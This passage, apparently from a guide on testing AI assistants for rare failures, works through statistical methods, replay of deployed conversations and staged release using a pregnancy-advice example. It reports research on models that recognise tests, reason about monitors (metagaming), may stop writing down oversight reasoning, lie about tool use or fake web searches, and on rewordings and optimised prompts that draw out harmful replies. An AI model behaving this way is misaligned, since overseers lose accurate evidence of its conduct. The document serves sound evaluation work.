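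For example, suppose a woman tells the assistant that she has a bad headache and sees spots. Suppose also that only two of the assistant's possible replies are bad.

| Bad reply | Probability from the original | Probability from the variant | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws from the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest and drink more water" | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 80 |
| "This is normal in late pregnancy" | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 10 |

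With these numbers, the estimate is (80 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. This matches the true failure rate, since the two probabilities under the original model add up to 0.0001. The actual counts vary by chance, so the estimate would typically be off by about 10%. The developer would need about 900,000 replies from the original model to be as precise. With 1,000 replies from that model, she would see no failures nine times in ten.

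The gains are smaller in practice because a real variant matches the original's failures less closely. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples. This check is imprecise for the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples contain only one failure on average when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. It also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failure. Direct sampling on this scale cannot confirm some of their far lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion.

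The method can go badly wrong if the variant rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Suppose that the original also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering the woman with irrelevant diet advice, while the variant does this only once in a million replies. The true failure probability is now 2 in 10,000. In 999 out of 1,000 tests of this size, no diet advice appears and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, half the true value. In the remaining test, one diet reply appears with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 10. The average over many such tests would be correct, but the developer runs only one.

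*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the original model. The method generates many replies at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it copies the unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in failure and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group still counts for its proper share. In three categories of harmful request, with 1,024 samples per estimate, the average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were 14% to 26% away from the results of direct sampling, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. However, the failures were not very rare, with probabilities between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, and each average covers only five runs.

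Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of widening the definition of failure after the samples had been collected. With a very small story-writing model, they reused samples collected under a narrow definition of a toxic story. For the widest definition, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low, because its variant had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The best version of Liu and colleagues' own method was off by about 1%. The assistant's developer could easily run into this problem if the midwives decided after the test that "see a doctor this week" should also count as a miss.

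Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a developer using another company's model may not have. Eshra and colleagues need only to send prompts and read the replies. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one reply in ten is longer than 500 words, one in ten of those is longer than 1,000, and one in ten of those is longer than 2,000, then one reply in 1,000 is longer than 2,000 words. At each stage, they generate new prompts similar to those that produced the longest replies so far. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long replies, using as few as 200 prompts. But the prompts are strings of words generated from random numbers, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

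### What one message shows about the next

Even a perfect estimate of how likely one message is to get a harmful reply may not predict the probability for other wordings of it. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimated probability was about 1 in a million when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. It was 19% for the most harmful rewording, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently".

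The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so these examples may exaggerate the effect. But direct sampling confirms that the effect is large. For each of 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B.

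This limits how much importance sampling can shorten the assistant's test. If every danger-sign message had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad reply, a precise estimate for one message would apply to all of them. But if the assistant always misread one message in 1,000 and never misread the rest, the developer could measure the probability perfectly for 300 messages and still have a 74% chance of including none that it misreads. To be 95% sure of including one, she would need the usual 2,995. The rewording results suggest that real models fall between these two cases, with risk varying enormously from one message to the next. The developer therefore needs some information about messages she has not tested.

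### Extrapolating from near failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how a model will behave on the worst of many future queries. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly drawn reply to it shows the behaviour. For the assistant, this is the chance that its reply to a particular message misses the danger sign. A message that passed with a 1 in 100 chance of failing is more worrying than one that passed with a 1 in a billion chance, although a zero-failure test counts them the same.

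They then ask how high the highest elicitation probabilities will be. The top-1/n quantile, Q(n), is the value that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

P(elicitation probability ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

With 1,000 test messages, the developer can estimate Q(1,000) roughly from the highest value she sees. If she expects 100,000 messages, she needs Q(100,000), which she has to extrapolate. The method has four steps:

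1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = a × score + b.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back into a probability to get the forecast of Q(n).

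The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, the largest value approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. When it does, the upper tail of the scores is close to a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for language models but don't prove it.

If the line is straight, the exponent in the forecast shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test messages, the tenth-highest miss probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴, with the other eight on the line between them. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, as n goes from 100 to 1,000. Dividing the exponent by 1.5 again gives 2.67, so the assistant should miss the worst of 10,000 messages with probability 10^−2.67, or about 1 time in 460. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast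 is 1 time in 60, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the worst of the test messages.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for information about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

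The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. But the assistant can miss a danger sign in countless ways of wording a reply, so the developer would have to draw many replies to each message or use importance sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly drew replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts extended to just 10,000 queries and the true probabilities were much higher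 than in the fixed-sentence tests.

Angell and colleagues combined the two methods. They estimated the risk of each of their 7,725 reworded requests, then used a random 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was probably easier than real use. Each request had 25 versions and the split was random, so almost every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. Future users will ask for things that are not rewordings of anything in the test set.

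A forecast of the worst message also doesn't estimate the average miss rate, which is what the assistant's requirement limits. An assistant could miss one unusual message every time and still be well below the limit, or it could exceed the limit by missing each message 1 time in 500, with no message standing out. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level, and the chance of at least one failure among n queries. The developer could use the first forecast to estimate how many women a year will send a message that the assistant is more likely than not to miss.

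### When the test messages lack a language

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. Even when the assumption holds, a small test set can lack a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using a model that was supposed to keep a password secret. About 1 prompt in 300 was a specially optimised attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line therefore described only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast was much too low.

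They built that example to make the forecast fail, but it also failed on real data. On user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. But their training data included the rare kinds of input, so someone had to know about those kinds beforehand.

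A language missing from the tests could cause the same problem for the assistant. Suppose the developer has extended it to ten languages, including Hausa, but takes all her test messages from clinics where nobody writes in Hausa. In use, 3% of danger-sign messages are in Hausa, and the assistant misses one in five of those but almost none in the other languages. Its overall miss rate is therefore about 6 in 1,000, six times the limit.

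With importance sampling, the developer would get a tiny failure probability for each test message, and these estimates could all be correct. Drawing more replies would make them more precise but no closer to the deployment failure rate of 6 in 1,000. If her ten highest scores were those in the example above, she would forecast that the assistant misses the worst of 100,000 messages 1 time in 60. But 3,000 of those messages would be in Hausa, and the assistant would miss about 600 of them. It would also almost certainly pass a zero-failure test on messages from the same clinics she tested.

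A search could find the problem quickly, because it doesn't depend on a sample of real messages. Ten danger-sign messages in Hausa would have an 89% chance of producing at least one miss. But somebody has to think of testing in Hausa. Midwives will tend to search in the languages they speak, and an automated auditor will probably not write in Hausa unless a seed instruction specifies it. A developer who overlooked Hausa when collecting messages may well overlook it again when writing the seed instructions.

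Messages from actual use would include Hausa even if she had not thought of it. Among 2,995 danger-sign messages drawn at random from all users, about 90 would be in Hausa, and the assistant would miss about 18 of those. She can draw such a sample only if women in Hausa-speaking areas already send messages to this assistant or a similar service.

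## Proofs, simulations and replayed conversations

A developer who could prove that the assistant always meets its requirement would not need to sample messages. Engineers can prove this kind of thing about some programs through formal verification, in which they write a requirement as a logical formula and prove that the program satisfies it. One method, model checking, uses a computer to explore every state that the program can reach within a model of its surroundings. If the requirement fails in any of them, the computer finds a sequence of events that leads to the failure. If the computer completes the search without finding a failure, the requirement holds in every case that the model contains.

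### A proof about an unmanned aircraft

Floridi and colleagues suggest using formal verification to check that autonomous vehicles would make the ethically preferable choice. They cite *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), which develops a verifiable way of choosing between plans. The same researchers detail an early version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which is about unmanned aircraft. Their program normally follows plans that obey the rules of the air. When none of these works, it gets new plans from separate planning software, which lists the harms each one risks. The program then uses a fixed ranking of harms to pick the least bad plan.

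In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. It may hit the runway lights if it turns left, a member of the airport staff if it turns right, or a manned aircraft crossing the runway if it continues straight on. The lights rank lowest of the three, so the program turns left.

Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to another scenario, in which an aircraft approaches head-on and may not get out of the way. In their model, this intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any plan could succeed or fail. The computer explored 54 states and took less than half a minute to prove each of four properties. Together, the four properties mean that whenever the program chooses a plan that risks harm, every plan it has not yet tried risks a harm at least as serious, by the program's own assessment. The proofs cover every possible sequence of events in the model,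 which a series of test flights could not do.

The proof depends on the program's information, which the researchers call its beliefs. Their 2016 paper claims only that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner failed to detect a mechanic kneeling behind the runway lights, the program would turn left and hit him, and the proof would still be correct. In the aircraft scenarios, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand and assumed that the designer knows every context in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2018) found in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the case studies for similar systems also used very simple interpretations of the surroundings or supplied the information ready-made.

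More recent work has the same limitation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a tool that checks the actual code a robot will run. Its example property to prove is that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal, but a robot with a broken position sensor could also satisfy this property.

The ranking of harms can be wrong too. The program listing for the brake-failure scenario ranks the harms in the opposite order to the text. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the program reportedly turned left. But a program that used the printed ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always follows its ranking could still succeed. Dennis and Fisher (2024) don't believe that asking stakeholders for their values is enough to guarantee that such a system is correct, and they note that some ethical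 dilemmas have no agreed solution.

Proofs can also take a long time. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) mentions that Dennis and colleagues needed four days to verify four properties for an unmanned vehicle.

### Proving part of the assistant correct

The developer can't prove the assistant's whole requirement in this way, because nobody has a formula for "this message describes heavy bleeding". She can prove part of it if she copies Noora Health's design, in which a language model extracts the symptoms and fixed rules decide what to do about them. Suppose the rules take as input whether each of 25 danger signs is present, which of five stages the pregnancy is in, and whether the medical history is known. This gives about 336 million possible inputs. At a million a second, a computer can try them all in under six minutes and establish that the rules call for urgent care whenever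 they receive a danger sign.

This would not show that the language model recognises the danger signs, so the developer still has to test the whole assistant on 2,995 danger-sign messages. The main benefit is that the developer can repeat the check in minutes when a clinician changes a rule.

### Simulation

Simulation can cover situations that are too complicated for a proof. Floridi and colleagues say it often lets developers test a much wider set of cases, but cannot always establish that a property necessarily holds. For the aircraft with failed brakes, a simulator could vary the speed, the wind and the wetness of the runway, while a model checker might treat each plan as simply succeeding or failing. The simulator's results would cover only the combinations someone had run.

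To test the assistant, a language model could play the women while other software delays messages, closes clinics and breaks the clinic directory. In one night, the developer could run thousands of conversations in which a woman mentions a headache and then, three messages later, blurred vision. Each time the assistant fails to connect the two symptoms, the developer has found a fault worth repairing. Finding no such failures is weaker evidence, because the simulated women may describe their symptoms more clearly than real women would.

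A simulation also contains the mistaken assumptions of the people who built it. The developers of the wildlife-patrol planner had assumed flat ground, where simulated rangers would have completed their routes without difficulty. They discovered their mistake by testing in the real terrain.

Some robots run their own simulations before they act. They predict how each possible action would affect people nearby, using simple assumptions about how people move, and then choose between the predicted outcomes. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied formal verification to a robot of this kind in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. According to Dennis and Fisher, this involved replacing the robot's numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. Such a proof covers how the robot compares the outcomes it predicts, but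 the predictions can still be wrong if a person moves unexpectedly.

### Replaying past conversations

Replay avoids the need to invent users, because a new model receives the openings of real conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has six steps:

1. **Sample openings.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
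2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers in place of the old one.
3. **Audit for unknown faults.** Automated software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the judges.** The researchers add any new fault to their list, then fix the instructions for the model that will judge each kind of misbehaviour.
5. **Predict the rates.** The share of replies that a judge flags is the forecast for real use.
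6. **Compare after release.** The same judges assess real conversations with the new model.

Freezing the judges keeps the researchers from adjusting their standards once they know the outcome, but it doesn't make the judges accurate. A judge that misses half of all failures would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, so the forecast would still look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts after the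 release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They could compare the two for only nine kinds of harmful content. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the older test did so in 7 (54%).

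Three of the older test's six errors were about extremism. The test had produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay would score 9 of 10 and the older test 7 of 10. Replay's advantage is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest, although the older test's inability to produce extremist replies is a real limitation.

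Replay also predicts how often a behavior will occur in deployment. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error of these predictions was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

A developer can make a forecast with much less work by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did. Replay did not beat this method overall. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this pattern to choose a method for each behaviour, because she finds out which rates have changed only after release.

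The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast from replay | Rate with GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

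The first row is the best argument for replay. Lies about tools became three times as common, and the old rate would have given no warning of this. The last row, calculator hacking, has the largest error. Here the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

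For a strict limit, such rare large errors matter more than the median error. Suppose replay predicts that a new version of the assistant will miss 0.2 danger signs in 1,000. If the true rate is 1.5 times as high, it is 0.3 in 1,000, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the forecast is as wrong as the one for calculator hacking, the true rate is about 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large restrict how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

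There is less evidence about unknown faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new fault they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. A fault that occurred in 3 of every 100,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times in that sample, probably often enough to be noticed, but the audit could have missed much rarer faults.

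### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test software behaves differently from the real service, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from the test set-up. They compared this result with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of different messages.

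The test set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the test generated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. This is encouraging because developers can fix their test software more easily than they can predict what people will write next month.

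Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also altering the models' instructions then. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Tools are harder to reproduce. If the assistant looks up a clinic's opening hours, a replay next month may get different hours from the ones the woman would have received. If it can book appointments, a replay must not book real ones. OpenAI faced this problem with programming agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task and can damage live systems. Its researchers used about 120,000 task records from employees and had a second model imitate the tools' responses.

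The researchers then showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both models. The result therefore shows that one particular model could not tell the difference, which is weaker than showing that agents behave identically with real and imitated tools.

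### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to its release. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which would misbehave less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

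Replayed public conversations predict AI misalignments surprisingly well for data two or three years old, but their accuracy depends on the kind of fault. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely linked to work with tools than for the rest. WildChat, the source of the conversations, contains little work with tools. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

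Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal that the model knew a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error on dishonesty-type behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll did find, however, that forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

They also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks. Or ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, could largely determine the Petri scores,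 and Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with a different judge and got almost the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the assistant is more careful when it recognises a test, 2,995 correct replies may be poor evidence of how it will respond to pregnant women in actual use.

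Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a given conversation was a test or real use. They had separate copies of the model search its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also measured metagaming, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is being tested. The figures below come from Williams and colleagues.

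| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The model recognised nearly every traditional test as a test, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. A midwife's tidy message that describes one symptom and ends with a question may look much like an exam question. The model took replayed conversations for tests about as often as it did real ones. Some real conversations looked like tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

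This comparison was an easy test of replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that their style differs from its own.

Written reasoning can also understate awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model in a scenario that tempted it to falsify records. Metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

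### What replay leaves out

Replay can only use conversations that people have already had, so it also misses any language that nobody has yet used with the assistant. If the new version accepts voice notes for the first time, replaying old text messages won't test how well it understands speech. A more capable model may also attract new uses. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn that this is not evidence about larger changes in what a model can do.

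Some past conversations are unavailable too. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve models. With similar exclusions, the assistant's developer would lose every message with a photograph of a pill packet, and perhaps many from women who don't want anyone to know they are pregnant. If the assistant handles those messages worse than others, the forecast will be too low.

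The method also regenerates only one reply, so it misses how the user would react to it. If the new assistant asks a bleeding woman an unnecessary question and she stops replying, the replay won't show that she stopped. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but this may not hold for users who are ill or frightened.

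Replaying old conversations still can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest a method like importance sampling, but it doesn't help with failures that no old conversation would trigger.

### What a small project can do

A first release has no past conversations to replay, and a charity may never have a million of them. The best substitute is probably messages from a similar service that people already run. If nurses have been answering pregnancy questions by phone message, the developer can ask to use those messages, with the women's consent and without names or phone numbers. Women may write differently to a nurse than to a machine, however. Public chat collections are easier to obtain and may reveal general faults such as made-up facts, but they are unlikely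 to contain many Yoruba messages about bleeding.

Once the assistant is in use, it is worth replaying even one month of messages before an update. With 50,000 messages, a fault that affects 6 in 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Someone still has to notice it, so the developer should have people read a random sample of the replies as well as those a model judge flags.

Before trusting the results, she should replay the current assistant on its own recent messages. Suppose it sent false alarms in reply to 3% of harmless messages last month, but only 1% of the same messages in the replay. The assistant has not changed, so the test set-up must differ from real use, perhaps because patient histories are missing. This kind of check requires no new messages, and OpenAI used it to find the source of its largest errors.

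She should also write down her forecasts before each update, starting with common events that she can check quickly. At 1,000 danger-sign messages a month, a forecast of 1 miss in 1,000 would take many months to check. But 1,000 harmless messages are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of about 3% to within roughly one percentage point. If her false-alarm forecast turns out badly wrong, she has reason to distrust her forecast of missed danger signs too, long before she can check it directly.

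## Releasing in stages

Replay and simulation use messages that women have already sent or that somebody invented. To find out how the assistant handles new messages, the developer has to release it. She can limit the harm by starting with many checks and few women. Before she removes a check or lets in more women, the assistant has to pass a gate, which is a condition she set in advance.

### Four stages for the assistant

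Suppose nurses already answer 50,000 pregnancy messages a month, of which 1,000 describe a danger sign. The developer could add the assistant to this service in four stages.

| Stage | What enters | What the developer measures | Gate | Who can halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Every message to the service. Nurses write the replies without seeing the assistant's | Misses, false alarms and reply times, and the nurses' own misses | 2,995 danger-sign messages in each language without a miss | The head nurse |
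| Use with every output checked | 5,000 messages. A nurse approves or rewrites each draft | How often nurses change a draft, and how many bad drafts they approve | Nurses catch 29 out of 29 planted bad drafts | Any nurse |
| Small live release | 50,000 messages from one district. Replies go out at once, and nurses read them the same day | Misses, with a running score | The score falls to −2.25 | Any nurse, or the software when the score reaches 2.89 |
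| Wider release | 500,000 messages from several districts | Misses in a random sample, and complaints | None, but each new language or channel starts with its own silent trial | Any nurse, the developer or the health authority |

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases but the people who make the decisions do not see its output. No woman receives the assistant's replies, so this is the best stage for the zero-failure test, which is the longest at three months. The nurses read every message anyway, so they can mark the danger signs as they go. Unlike a replay, the trial also uses the current clinic directory and includes questions that women have only just started asking.

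A silent trial can't show how women react to the assistant, because the conversation follows the nurse's replies and nobody answers the assistant's questions. It also raises an ethical problem, because if the assistant flags a danger sign that the nurse overlooked, the developer knows that a woman may be in danger. The developer should arrange beforehand for a midwife to review every such disagreement the same day and phone the woman if necessary, even though this makes the trial less silent.

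Once nurses start approving drafts, a bad reply reaches a woman only if the assistant and the nurse both fail. If the assistant misses 1 danger sign in 500 and nurses approve 1 in 10 of those bad drafts, about 1 danger-sign message in 5,000 gets a bad reply. But a nurse who has approved 300 good drafts in a row may stop reading closely. To check this, the developer can slip in drafts she knows are bad and have software block them from being sent. If the nurses catch 29 out of 29, she can conclude, as with a model judge, that they overlook fewer than 1 in 10 drafts of that kind.

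In the small live release, a woman may act on a bad reply before anyone else has read it, but the nurses can still phone her later that day. In the wider release, the nurses can read only a sample of the replies, so some failures will go unnoticed.

Halting the assistant also becomes harder as the release grows. If a nurse can answer 100 messages a day, 17 nurses can take over a service that receives 50,000 messages a month, but a service that receives 500,000 needs about 170. A developer who has laid off the nurses can no longer halt the assistant without leaving women's messages unanswered.

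### What a stage without a miss shows

Suppose the assistant did well in the silent trial but misses 1 in 500 danger signs in live use, which is twice the limit. This could happen if women give a machine less detail than they give a nurse. The table shows the chance of at least one miss in each stage, at this rate and two others.

| Messages in the stage | Danger-sign messages | If the assistant misses 1 in 20 | If it misses 1 in 500 | If it misses 1 in 1,000 |
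|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 99% | 18% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | Near certain | 86% | 63% |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | Near certain | Near certain | Near certain |

A stage of 5,000 messages will almost certainly expose a gross fault, such as software that cuts off the ends of long messages. It can hardly distinguish an assistant at the limit from one at twice the limit, because both will probably finish the stage without a miss. In the largest stage, both will almost certainly miss someone, so a rule of "halt at the first miss" would stop an acceptable assistant too. The number of misses is more informative there, since the developer should expect about 10 at the limit and about 20 at twice the limit, or 1 in 500. But by the time the developer has counted 20 misses, 20 women have had a bad reply.

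### A running score that halts the release

The developer therefore needs a rule that tolerates an occasional miss but reacts quickly to several. As the section on low failure rates explained, she can't keep extending an ordinary test until the result looks good, because this gives a bad assistant extra chances to pass. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every single observation. For the assistant, it works like this:

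1. **Choose two miss rates.** The developer picks 1 in 1,000 as acceptable and 1 in 200 as unacceptable.
2. **Choose two error limits.** She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which means halting an assistant at the acceptable rate, and a 10% risk of a missed fault, which means passing one at the unacceptable rate.
3. **Update the score after each danger-sign message.** It starts at zero. A miss is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so it adds ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609. A correct reply is slightly less likely at that rate, so it adds ln(0.995/0.999), which is about −0.004.
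4. **Halt or pass.** The release halts if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. It passes the gate if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or about −2.25. Between these values, the stage continues.

The score is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. A score of 2.89 means the results so far are 18 times as likely under the unacceptable rate as under the acceptable one.

An assistant with no misses passes after 561 correct replies to danger-sign messages, which takes about 28,000 messages of all kinds. Each miss raises the number of correct replies needed by about 401, so an assistant with one miss needs 962. A single miss never halts the release, but two in the first 83 danger-sign messages do, as do three in the first 486. An assistant that misses 1 in 20 danger-sign messages has about a 92% chance of missing at least two of the first 83.

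This is usually quicker than a test of fixed length. With the same two rates and error limits, a fixed test needs about 1,340 danger-sign messages and allows three misses. Wald's test needs about 870 on average if the assistant is exactly at the limit, but it has no maximum length. For example, an assistant with two misses after 1,000 danger-sign messages has a score of about −0.8 and has to stay in the small release for longer.

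Passing does not prove that the assistant meets its limit. A run of 561 correct replies rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 1 in 187. The test distinguishes a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 200, but assistants with rates in between often pass. An assistant that misses 1 in 500 passes about 77% of the time. The developer could lower the unacceptable rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500, but then even a perfect assistant would need about 2,250 correct replies to pass.

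The error limits also hold only if somebody notices every miss. If the nurses overlook half of them, an assistant that misses 1 in 200 appears to miss 1 in 400, and its chance of passing rises from about 10% to about 60%. If the developer changes the assistant during the stage, she has to reset the score to zero.

### Which contexts should come first

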